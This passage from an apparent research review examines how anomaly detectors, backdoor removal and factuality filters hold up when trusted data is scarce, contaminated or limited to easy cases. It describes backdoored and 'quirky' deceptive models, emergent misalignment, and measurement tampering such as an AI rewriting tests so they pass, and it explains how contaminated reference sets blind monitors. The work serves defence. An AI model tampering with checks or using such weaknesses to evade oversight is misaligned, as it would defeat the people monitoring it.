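3. It changes the weights slightly, many times in a row. Each change combines a step that reduces the loss on the sampling set, some random noise and a pull back towards the original weights.
4. After each change, it measures the model's loss on its original answer to each example. This gives every example a trace, such as 1,750 losses in a row.
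5. It calculates the correlation between the new input's trace and each reference trace, then averages the correlations. A low average suggests that the model handled the new input by a different mechanism.

Suppose a classifier labels several photographs "aeroplane" because it recognises wings. Weakening its recognition of wings will raise the loss on all of them together. If another photograph gets the same label because of a backdoor trigger, its loss may barely change. For image classifiers, the researchers also tried averaging the correlations within each class and using the highest class average, since a normal image should resemble the trusted images of at least one class.

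They varied the size of the reference set from 50 to 2,500 images on a CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor called Blended, which mixes a faint pattern into the image. With 50 images, the class-based score already had an AUROC of 0.988, and it improved little beyond 250 images. These counts exclude the sampling set, which contained another 2,500 clean images in the main experiments.

The researchers then contaminated the reference set with images carrying either the same trigger as the test images or a different one, WaNet, which warps the image slightly.

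| Contamination of reference set | AUROC, average over all images | AUROC, highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1%, same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 2%, same trigger | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| 5%, same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 1%, different trigger | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 2%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| 5%, different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |

Most of this pattern follows from simple algebra. Let b be the typical correlation between a triggered image and a clean one, and t the correlation between two images with the same trigger. With a clean reference set, a triggered image scores about b. If a share c of the set has the same trigger, it scores (1 − c)b + ct, an increase of c(t − b). At 5% contamination, the increase is 0.05(t − b). A different trigger works by another mechanism, so reference images that contain one probably have a correlation close to b with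 the test image, and the score hardly changes.

The class-based score may be more fragile because the backdoor makes the model assign every triggered image to the same class. If the detector groups images by that assigned class, the 125 triggered images in a set of 2,500 would make up about a third of their group. A triggered image's score would then rise by a third of the difference between t and b instead of a twentieth.

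Whether the decline is graceful, as Keenan and colleagues describe it, depends on the allowed false positive rate (FPR). If scores followed two normal distributions with the same spread, the fall from 0.997 to 0.878 would reduce detection at a 1% FPR from 94% to 25%. For the simple average, the fall from 0.984 to 0.931 would reduce it from 76% to 41%. The researchers did not measure detection at a fixed FPR under contamination. They also contaminated only the reference set, so the effect of bad examples in the sampling set is unknown.

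The method also performed well on language models with planted backdoors, with AUROCs of 0.98 or more using 313 reference examples and 4,096 sampling examples. Attackers can sometimes disguise a model's activations to fool detectors that read them, but this method avoids that weakness by using losses instead. However, it took about 26 seconds per input on an 8-billion-parameter model, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster monitor has already flagged.

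### Failed runs among the trusted agent runs

Contamination had a different effect on two detectors of agent failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied an AI agent that used tools to help simulated airline and retail customers. Many of its failures produced no error. Typically, the agent stopped early and politely handed the customer to a human. Both detectors used only successful runs as their reference.

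The internal-signal detector reads the model's activations just before each step the agent takes. From the trusted runs, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of each of the activation's d coordinates. If h is the activation at a new step, μ the vector of means and σ the vector of standard deviations, the step's score is

z = ‖(h − μ)/σ‖ / √d.

Each step's score is roughly how many standard deviations the step is from normal, and a run's score is that of its most unusual step. The text-embedding detector instead converts everything the agent wrote during a run into one vector and measures its distance from the average vector of the trusted runs.

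The trusted set contained 21 successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif added one to nine failed runs to it, recalculated the references and tested both detectors on the remaining runs. They repeated this 50 times at each contamination level.

| Failed runs added | Contamination | AUROC, internal signal | AUROC, text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.846 | 0.852 |
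| 2 | 8.7% | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| 5 | 19.2% | 0.848 | 0.816 |
| 9 | 30% | 0.849 | 0.753 |

The researchers attribute the difference to what each detector averages. The internal detector averages steps, and a failed run usually looks normal until the agent gives up, so most of the run's steps do not harm the reference. Suppose 9 of 30 runs failed, every run has ten steps, and only the last step of a failed run is unusual. Then 30% of the runs are bad but only 3% of the steps are. The text detector averages one vector per run, so the words the agent used to give up affect 30% of its vectors.

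The internal detector would be less protected against failures that affect every step, such as an agent that pursues the wrong goal from the start. Some of the failed runs in this study consisted only of the step where the agent gave up, but each of these runs added only one step to the average.

The absolute AUROCs are somewhat too high because the successful runs were scored against a reference that included them. When Naagarajan and Streif left each successful run out of its own reference, the AUROCs without contamination fell to 0.781 for the internal signal and 0.805 for the text embedding. With only 21 successes, the small rise from 0.842 to 0.849 is probably noise, but the larger fall in the text detector's AUROC is easier to trust.

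The internal detector also needed few trusted runs. With a random five of the 21, its AUROC was still above 0.81.

### Why some detectors collapse

A flexible classifier can fit a single example, so one bad image can teach it a rule that applies to every image with the same trigger. In an average over n examples, each example has a weight of only 1/n, which is probably why the functional-attribution and agent-failure detectors degraded slowly.

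Averaging helps less when the attack is only a small part of what the detector measures. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) presents a monitor designed to detect attackers who send a language model many queries to train a copy of it. Each query may look harmless, so the monitor compares windows of 1,500 queries with a pool of past harmless queries. It converts every query into a vector and uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how much the window and the pool differ. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the 95th percentile of the differences between batches drawn from the pool.

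The researchers mixed attack queries into the pool, recalculated the threshold and measured how often different windows raised an alarm.

| Attack queries in the pool | Alarms on harmless windows | Alarms on windows with 5% attack queries | Alarms on windows with 10% attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

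MMD is the distance between two averages, taken after the vectors are mathematically transformed. Let D be the distance between pure attack traffic and harmless traffic. If a share w of the window and a share c of the pool are attack queries, the squared distance between the window and the pool is (w − c)²D², apart from sampling noise, so only the gap between the two shares matters. The table closely matches this. In all four cases with a gap of five percentage points, 57% to 63% of windows raised an alarm, whether the extra attack queries were in the window or the pool. Almost no windows raised an alarm when the shares were equal.

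This also explains why false alarms rose sharply. Contamination usually makes them rarer, but that result applies when bad examples affect only the threshold. Here they also changed the score, so purely harmless traffic looked abnormal. Windows made up entirely of attack queries still raised an alarm every time, because a gap of 90 points or more is easy to detect.

The damage also depends on how closely the contaminants match the later attack. In the extraction study, the contaminants came from the same source as the test attacks, which is the most damaging case. Contaminants with a different trigger barely affected functional attribution, although the experiment did not test whether they made attacks using that other trigger harder to detect. If an operator finds a few old jailbreaks in a trusted set, the monitor will therefore probably be weakest against similar jailbreaks.

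The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. The frequency detector's 3.11% is a catch rate under a fixed decision rule, while the agent study reports AUROC. If the operator of the agent monitor also used the contaminated set of 30 runs to set the alarm threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, the nine failed runs in the set would raise that threshold. Even with a perfect AUROC, the monitor would then catch only 30% of new failures, assuming the nine were typical.

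A steady AUROC can also mean that the detector never worked well. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) tests a detector that compares a model's uncertainty about each token with the uncertainty in a reference set of accurate outputs. Its median AUROC was 0.6531 with a clean reference set and 0.6533 when half the set consisted of hallucinated tokens. The paper calls this remarkably robust, but explains that accurate and hallucinated outputs had very similar distributions of uncertainty. Replacing one with the other therefore changed the reference very little. The internal signal in the agent study separated successes from failures much better, so its steady results are stronger evidence of robustness.

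## Experiments where only easy cases can be trusted

A trusted set with no bad examples can still mislead a monitor if it contains only cases that are easy to check. A reviewer can confirm that a four-line function works, but may not be able to tell whether a large program written by an AI agent hides a flaw. Operators most need a monitor for the large program. Their trusted set therefore differs from the harmless cases the monitor will score, and adding more easy examples does not fix this.

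Researchers test monitors on tasks where they know every answer, because they could not score the results on tasks that nobody can check. They train the monitors only on the easy cases.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned eight language models on each set. The resulting quirky models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and follow a faulty rule when "Bob" appears. Under Bob's rule for addition, a sum is correct only if its first digit is one too high, so the model agrees that 34 + 25 = 69. Under his rule for whether a city has more than 30,000 people, the answer depends on whether the city is in one of the ten most populous countries. These faulty rules sometimes still give the right answer.

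The researchers ranked the questions in each set by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum, and labelled the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard. The detector trains only on Alice's easy questions and must then separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Its trusted set contains no examples of Bob's behaviour, and even the honest test questions are harder than any in that set.

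### Distance from the easy cases

The detector starts with probes on the model's layers, trained to predict Alice's answers to easy questions. For each question, the probes' outputs form a list of numbers, x. The detector calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these lists over Alice's easy questions, and scores a new question by its Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

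This is the distance from the trusted average, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between the numbers.

Suppose x consists of two uncorrelated numbers, one that tracks difficulty and one that tracks how the model reached its answer. Both average zero across Alice's easy questions. Difficulty has a standard deviation of only 0.5, because the set contains no hard questions, and the other number has a standard deviation of 2. The table shows three new questions.

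| Question | Difficulty | How the model answered | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, hard | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bob, easy | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Bob, hard | 2 | 6 | 5 |

If the trusted scores follow normal distributions, a threshold of about 2.45 gives 5% false alarms on easy questions. All three questions exceed it, including Alice's honest one, which also looks more anomalous than Bob's easy one. This happens because the trusted set contains only easy cases, which narrows the range of difficulty that counts as normal and makes any hard case look extreme.

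A monitor can have a perfect AUROC and still raise false alarms. Bob's hard question scores higher than Alice's, so a test that compares only those two would give an AUROC of 1, even though the deployed monitor would falsely flag every honest question like Alice's. The ranking also becomes more fragile as questions get harder. At a difficulty of 6, the distances are 12 for Alice and 12.4 for Bob, so a slightly harder honest question would outrank Bob's.

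Mallen and colleagues reported only AUROC, and noted that choosing a threshold may be difficult when the detector has to treat honest hard cases as normal. Their best detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95 over 11 of the question sets. Scores were lowest for capital cities, book authors and science questions, where the models had barely learned to answer differently as Bob.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. Every honest prompt contained "Alice" and every dishonest one contained "Bob", so a detector could succeed by flagging an unfamiliar name.

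### Names that do not overlap

The researchers worked with EleutherAI, a research group that later made the test harder. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* and a 2025 paper by Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, use 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contains four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contains the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like names, so an unfamiliar name no longer identifies Bob. On the Mistral 7B model, this change improved detection only on modular addition and made it much worse on many other tasks.

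Johnston and colleagues compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The table gives AUROCs for two detectors that combine activation-based scores from several layers. The one-at-a-time detector uses the local outlier factor, which checks whether a case lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours do. The batch detector also uses unlabelled test cases.

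| Task | Mistral, one at a time | Mistral, batch | Llama, one at a time | Llama, batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| Hemispheres | 0.846 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.622 |
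| Review sentiment | 0.658 | 0.975 | 0.488 | 0.789 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.386 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.513 | 0.814 | 0.558 | 0.571 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Both detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but on Llama the one-at-a-time detector was close to chance on everything else. Its low scores on hemispheres, science questions and implication mean little, because Llama had barely learned Bob's rule for those tasks. City populations and sentiment are clearer failures, since Llama did behave differently as Bob on both. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour without these methods reliably detecting it. EleutherAI then gave the work lower priority.

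High scores can also be misleading. Detectors separated Alice from Bob almost perfectly on modular addition, even though Mistral had barely learned Bob's rule for that task. They must have relied on some other difference between the prompts, such as a general distinction the model had learned between the two groups of names. The detectors also did about as well when Alice and Bob gave the same answer as when they disagreed. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims for this result, but a detector that only recognised which group a name belonged to would produce it too.

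### Harmless novelty and misconduct

The main objection to these detectors is that they only measure how unfamiliar a model's processing is. Honest work on a hard problem may require processing that no easy problem uses, and a trusted set of easy cases doesn't show how to distinguish that processing from misconduct.

The science questions fit this objection. The correct answer was "yes" for over 99% of the easy questions and "no" for over 99% of the hard ones, so an honest answer to a hard question was unusual. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.464 across layers, so honest hard cases looked slightly more anomalous than Bob's. Johnston and colleagues did not intend such an extreme imbalance, but an operator who trusts only easy cases could create a similar one without noticing.

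However, detectors can sometimes catch misconduct in novel cases. For city populations, the correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and "no" for all of her hard ones, yet Mistral's detectors still ranked Bob's cases above Alice's almost perfectly. When EleutherAI plotted activations from one of Mistral's middle layers, Alice's and Bob's cases separated along the direction of greatest variation, while easy and hard questions separated largely along the direction of second-greatest variation. As in the two-number example above, honesty and difficulty lay in different directions.

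Even there, the detector's AUROC shows only that Bob's hard cases scored higher than Alice's. A threshold set on the easy questions might still flag most of Alice's hard ones. To avoid this, the operator needs a way to learn which direction represents difficulty.

### Information from untrusted batches

One reply to the objection is that operators also have plenty of unlabelled traffic. A batch of it shows how current cases vary, even if nobody knows which ones are bad.

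The batch detector in the table uses a score called quantum entropy. It first rescales the activations so that trusted cases vary equally in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the new batch varies most and gives extra weight to a case's distance along that direction.

In the two-number example, rescaling puts every hard question at about 4 for difficulty. It puts Alice's questions at about 0 and Bob's at about 3 for how the model answered. If difficulty varies as much within the batch as it did among the trusted cases, its variance is 1. If half the batch is Bob's, the variance in how the model answered is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25. The detector therefore gives more weight to the direction that separates Alice from Bob. The shift in difficulty has little effect because it moves every case by about the same amount.

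This works less well if misconduct is rare. If Bob is responsible for 1% of the batch, the variance in his direction is only 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 3² = 1.09. If the standard deviation of difficulty were 5% greater in the batch than in the trusted set, the variance in the difficulty direction would be 1.10, and the detector would pick difficulty instead. The detector could also pick the wrong direction if a batch mixed moderately hard and extremely hard tasks.

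The experiments did not test rare misconduct, because Bob's cases were common in the test data. Under those favourable conditions, EleutherAI found that the best batch detector on Mistral had an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.87 for the best detector that scored cases one at a time. Two other batch detectors averaged 0.828 and 0.778, below the best one-at-a-time detectors. On Llama, using batches raised the AUROC for sentiment from 0.488 to 0.789 but lowered it for city populations. The sources disagree about what the batch contained. EleutherAI's second update describes it as easy examples from both Alice and Bob, which would expose the detector to Bob's behaviour without the change in difficulty.

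Adding untrusted data made another of the 2023 methods worse. Besides flagging unusual cases, Mallen and colleagues tried to read the correct answer from the model's activations while it answered as Bob. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions did this fairly well on Bob's hard ones. The best method had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.53 for following Bob's rule and 0.87 for a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions. Some of their methods need almost no labels because they look for a direction in which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. When the researchers fitted two of these methods to all the data instead of just Alice's easy questions, the share of the performance gap they closed fell from 54% to 15% for one and from 54% to 36% for the other.

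A batch detector also requires the operator to wait for a batch. The wait may be acceptable when filtering training data, but detection would come too late if the first case of misconduct could do serious harm.

### Features beyond activations

Another reply is that better features could separate unusual reasoning from unusual subject matter. Johnston and colleagues tested several alternatives to activations:

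- Attribution features estimate how much the model's answer would change if the experimenter replaced the output of an attention head, a component that moves information between words, with its average.
- Probe-shift features estimate how much such a change would reduce the accuracy of a probe trained to predict the model's answer.
- Sparse-autoencoder features break activations down into a large number of patterns, only a few of which are active at once.
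- Normalising flows transform activations so that they follow a simpler distribution.
- A misconception probe learns to separate common misconceptions from correct statements.
- A rephrasing test measures how easily a suggested answer in the prompt changes the model's own answer.

Attribution features produced the clearest success, raising the AUROC of the local outlier factor from 0.513 to 0.957 on Mistral's implication task. But they lowered it from 0.658 to 0.432 on sentiment. Averaged over all tasks, attribution and activation features were almost equal on Mistral, at 0.850 and 0.846, and activations did slightly better on Llama.

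An operator would therefore need labelled misconduct to find out which features suit the task. Simple combinations of the two did not solve this, because they were no better than activations alone. Sparse autoencoders and normalising flows performed about the same as a Mahalanobis distance on ordinary activations. The misconception probe averaged 0.642, and the rephrasing test averaged 0.506, barely better than chance.

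The success of detectors based on activations depended mainly on how far apart Alice's and Bob's average activations were, relative to the overall spread. EleutherAI found that this separation explained the Mahalanobis detector's performance very well and was smaller on Llama. But an operator cannot calculate the separation without knowing which cases are Bob's. The spread of the model's outputs, which can be measured without labels, predicted detector performance only modestly.

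Functional attribution is a newer method that uses losses instead of activations. Keenan and colleagues present early evidence that it can also flag images unlike the trusted ones. This counts as a success in their setting, but if the trusted set contains only easy cases, honest hard cases are also unlike the trusted ones, and the method might flag those too. It would need to be tested on such cases to find out.

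### Several measurements of one outcome

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gave detectors a different kind of extra information, several measurements for each case. Measurement tampering means making measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure. For example, an AI model asked to fix a program might alter the tests so that they pass. The measurements can disagree when tampering only partly succeeds.

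One of its four datasets consists of short Python programs in which a robber may steal a diamond from a vault. Three checks report the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and a printed description of its contents. A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three, for example by leaving an equally hard rock and rewriting the other two checks. The detector must tell these fake successes from real ones.

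The trusted set contains 5,000 programs built from 29 easy templates, chosen so that the checks never report that the diamond is present when it is gone. The untrusted set contains 20,000 programs built from those templates and 76 harder ones. Of these 20,000 programs, 40% are real successes and 10% are fake ones. The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in its activations.

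Dirtiness probing tests the novelty objection. It trains a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, even though most of the untrusted successes are real. If fake successes are stranger than real hard ones, the probe should score them as more likely to be untrusted. This method gave an AUROC of 0.91 on the diamond dataset.

Another technique trains a probe to separate trusted cases from untrusted cases whose measurements conflict, on the theory that failed tampering resembles successful tampering. It did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.93. The conflicting cases all came from the harder set, so the probe could also have learned to recognize difficulty.

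Results on the other datasets were weaker:

- In stories about an AI system trying to meet a profit target, both techniques beat simple baselines but remained far from perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories ranked fake successes above real ones.
- In an artificial task about properties of edited text, both techniques beat the baselines, though neither matched a probe trained on the true labels.
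- In a task about whether code was correct, neither technique beat the simplest baselines. The trusted functions had at most four lines, and the models struggled even to predict the test results.

Roger and colleagues suggest that the last two datasets may be harder because failed tampering leaves no clear evidence in them. None of the datasets involved an AI system trying to avoid detection.

The researchers also tested a possible solution to the threshold problem on the benchmark's diamond dataset. They modelled the scores of apparent successes as a mixture of two normal distributions, one for real successes and one for fakes, and used this to choose a threshold that should let 5% of fakes through, without using labels. The resulting thresholds let through 3.8% of fakes with the disagreement probe and 3.5% with dirtiness probing. Unlabelled data can therefore help set a threshold for hard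 cases, but only if there are enough fakes to form a visible group. If only one success in 10,000 were fake, the mixture model could easily classify a cluster of unusual honest cases as fakes. Roger and colleagues warn that real data may contain several clusters of real successes and several of fakes.

More realistic data has since become available. *MALT* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, is a labelled collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. It covers 403 tasks and 21 models, and METR has made 7,179 of the transcripts public. METR built it to measure how accurately monitors detect problem behaviour. Researchers could use it to fit a detector on the easiest tasks and then measure its false alarms on honest attempts at the hardest.

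The most direct evidence that an additional signal can reduce false alarms from harmless novelty comes from *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from tables of data. A test for changes in the data, used alone, raised false alarms on 50% of harmless changes. Also requiring a sufficient drop in the model's confidence reduced this to 17%, while detection of harmful changes fell only from 80% to 77%.

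Confidence may be less useful for catching misconduct in language models. EleutherAI found that Mistral was often confidently wrong on the quirky tasks outside arithmetic, so a monitor that required a drop in confidence could miss those cases.

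## Experiments on repair with little clean data

Besides scoring inputs and setting alarm thresholds, developers use trusted data to remove harmful behaviour from a model by retraining it, to filter doubtful claims out of its answers, and to adjust the results of an inaccurate AI judge. These corrections fail in different ways when the trusted data is scarce or unlike the cases that matter. A retrained model may lose some of its abilities, which the operator can discover by testing it on other clean examples. It may also keep some of the harmful behaviour, which clean examples will not reveal. Filtering claims or adjusting a judge's results may leave the operator with a wrong number, such as a guarantee of 90% accuracy that the answers do not meet.

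### Removing backdoors from image classifiers

The simplest way to remove a backdoor is to train the finished model a little further on clean examples (fine-tuning). This often fails because no clean example contains the trigger. The model already classifies these examples correctly, so the extra training may barely change how it responds to the trigger.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* tested eight existing defences, assuming a clean reference set equal to 5% of the training data. One of them, Fine-Pruning, deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the model. On CIFAR-10, it left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged at 93.68%, but the BadNets attack still succeeded every time. Testing the model only on clean images would not reveal that the repair had failed.

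The paper's own method uses only clean images to estimate the trigger's effect inside the model. It works on the latent representation, the list of numbers that the model's final layer turns into a classification. For each class, the method computes the smallest single change to this representation that would make the model assign every clean image to that class. A backdoor makes this change unusually small for the attacker's chosen class. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, the change for the attacker's class was 2.35 standard deviations smaller than average, while the next smallest was only 0.44 standard deviations below average.

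The method then fine-tunes the model to classify each clean image correctly with and without that change added to its representation. The model learns to resist the trigger's effect even though the defender has never seen the trigger. The table gives averages over six attacks for three reference set sizes, each expressed as a share of the training data.

| Dataset | Measure | Before repair | 1% | 5% | 10% |
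|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 93.73% | 90.64% | 92.24% | 92.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 99.71% | 0.96% | 2.43% | 2.95% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Accuracy | 94.23% | 70.17% | 93.94% | 94.34% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Attack success | 98.95% | 0.00% | 2.39% | 1.66% |
| TinyImageNet | Accuracy | 62.16% | 56.73% | 58.88% | 55.08% |
| TinyImageNet | Attack success | 99.82% | 0.01% | 0.41% | 0.04% |

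On all three datasets, the smallest reference set removed almost all of the backdoor behaviour. The paper attributes the large loss of accuracy on GTSRB to the complexity of the traffic-sign data. A shortage of images per class does not fully explain the loss, because accuracy fell much less on TinyImageNet, where one percent of the data is only five images per class, compared with fewer than ten on GTSRB.

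The fine-tuning settings may have contributed. The researchers weighted the part of the training that resists the trigger four times as heavily on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10, and 20 times as heavily as on TinyImageNet. Increasing this weight generally lowered accuracy. They chose the high value for GTSRB because some attacks survived at lower values. An operator could not choose the weight this way, because measuring attack success requires the trigger.

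More clean data did not always remove the backdoor more completely. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, attack success after repair was 3.53% with the smallest reference set and 14.18% with the largest. Fine-tuning can also bring a backdoor back. In a separate test on GTSRB, deleting suspicious neurons cut BadNets' attack success from 100% to 0.30%. Fine-tuning the same model on clean images then raised attack success to 98.81%, while accuracy improved slightly. All these tests used clean reference sets. The experiments on Neural Cleanse and I-BAU showed that a few poisoned images in the reference set can badly weaken other removal methods.

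### Unlearning a backdoor in a language model

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a monitor to guide the repair of language models. The monitor learns typical activations from half of a clean set and uses the other half to set a threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. It then flags incoming texts that probably contain a trigger.

The repair trains a copy of the model to produce outputs as different as possible from the original's on flagged texts, while still labelling clean texts correctly. This is a form of unlearning, which means training a model to lose a particular behaviour.

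The researchers tested four models and four attacks on SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The attacks succeeded 82% to 100% of the time before repair and at most 5.81% of the time afterwards. Accuracy usually fell by less than five percentage points, but for one attack on Qwen 2.5 3B it fell from 95.66% to 83.53%.

Further tests on the BERT model showed that the repair needed both goals. Training only on flagged texts removed the backdoor but made the model unusable, while training only on clean texts kept accuracy high but left the backdoor in place.

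Hu and colleagues report a good AUROC for the monitor with as few as 200 clean examples, but they did not test whether 200 are enough to preserve the model's abilities during the repair. The method also needs triggered texts to flag, so it may not help an operator who wants to repair a model before anyone has used the backdoor.

The repair was weaker when the attacker trained the model to give triggered and clean texts similar activations. For an attack triggered by biblical style, this training raised the attack's success rate on BERT after repair from 5.81% to 12.28%.

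### Reversing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found that a small number of good examples could reverse most of it.

A team at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it further on correct examples. After 120 examples of secure code, 0.1% of its answers to 44 test prompts were misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. (A summary table in the paper gives the number of examples as 200.) The same amount of correct health advice left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

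So few examples may have been enough because the insecure code had taught the model little that was new. Wang and colleagues found that bad training data strengthened an internal feature associated with morally questionable characters. GPT-4o had probably learned this feature from its original training text, and suppressing it reduced misalignment. If the bad examples mainly made the model act like a character it had already learned, a few good examples might make it stop.

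The repair looked less complete in a broader set of tests than in the headline figures. Every type of misaligned behaviour declined, but some were still above their original levels after 720 examples. The model repaired with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples unrelated to the original fault may therefore suppress the wider misalignment while leaving more of that fault in place. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

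Standard test questions can also miss harm that remains after repair. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of benign chat. They asked the repaired models eight questions unrelated to code, with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

After 10,000 benign examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave none. The 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400 (100 per question across three training runs), so it is a rough estimate at best.

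The hidden effect was much larger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a single training run. A GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% benign chat gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 22.3% of questions with the Python instruction. Coding cues acted much like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted one. An operator can test for this by writing prompts that resemble the bad training data, but one who inherits a model may not know what that data looked like.

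Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether a repair survives further training on bad data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The repair at first looked fast and permanent, because misalignment dropped sharply after about 40 safe examples and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths of the two sets, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. Rao and colleagues saw similar trends with medical advice.

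They did not test OpenAI's datasets, so their result does not show that the 120-example repair was also due to length. But it shows that a small clean set can appear to work for reasons other than being clean. Repeating the repair with clean examples that match the bad ones in length and format would be a good check.

### Removing false claims from answers

Conformal factuality leaves the model as it is and filters its answers, using much the same ranking method that sets alarm thresholds. It has four steps:

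1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims.
2. A scorer rates how likely each claim is to be true, often by comparing it with a reference text.
3. For each question in a calibration set with known true and false claims, the method finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim from the answer.
4. The method combines these thresholds into one and deletes every claim in a new answer that does not score above it.

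If the false claims in a calibration answer score 0.3 and 0.6, that answer's threshold is 0.6. If the operator has 50 calibration questions and wants 90% of answers to contain no false claims, the method takes 90% of 51, rounds up to 46 and uses the 46th-lowest threshold. For a 99% target it would need the 51st-lowest, but there are only 50 thresholds, so it would have to delete every claim.

Like the guarantee for alarm thresholds, this guarantee requires exchangeability and holds only on average over calibration sets. With calibration sets of 50 questions, all with different thresholds, one set in twenty gives a true rate below about 83% when the target is 90%.

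*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the calibration data comes from a different model. The researchers gave open-source models reference texts and had them write biographies, solve competition mathematics problems and answer questions from search engines. They set one threshold using the model's own answers to 50 held-out questions, and another using 50 claims that GPT-4 wrote and humans annotated.

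With the GPT-4 claims, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The shortfall was largest in mathematics. Some scorers that check whether the reference text supports a claim maintained factuality on Qwen3-4B, but only by deleting many more true claims. They were less reliable on Llama and SmolLM2 models.

This failure is hard to notice because a filtered answer looks the same whether or not the guarantee holds. The statistics can hide the opposite failure, a filter that is too strict. An answer with no claims left counts as factual, so such a filter can reach its target by returning nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim, and how often those answers were free of false claims.

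They then replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with convincing false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding false claims to the calibration set helped only if there were enough. When 25% of the test claims were replacements, a calibration set with 10% replacements still missed the factuality target. A set with 25% came close, but left many more answers empty. The operator would also have to guess in advance what share to add.

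### Correcting an AI judge

An operator might use an AI judge to estimate what share of conversations violate a policy. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of violations that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of harmless conversations that it passes. If p is the share of all conversations that it flags, the correction that Lee and colleagues use, known as the Rogan–Gladen formula, puts the true share of violations at

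θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the judge flags 12% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The formula gives 0.07/0.75, so about 9.3% of conversations are violations.

The operator has to estimate the specificity by running the judge on conversations that people have confirmed are harmless. The table shows how much sampling error in that estimate can change the answer. It uses approximate 95% intervals and treats the flag rate and sensitivity as exact.

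| Harmless conversations labelled | Range for specificity | Range for true violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.7% to 99.3% | 4% to 14% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% to 96.4% | 7.7% to 10.9% |
| 10,000 | 94.6% to 95.4% | 8.8% to 9.8% |

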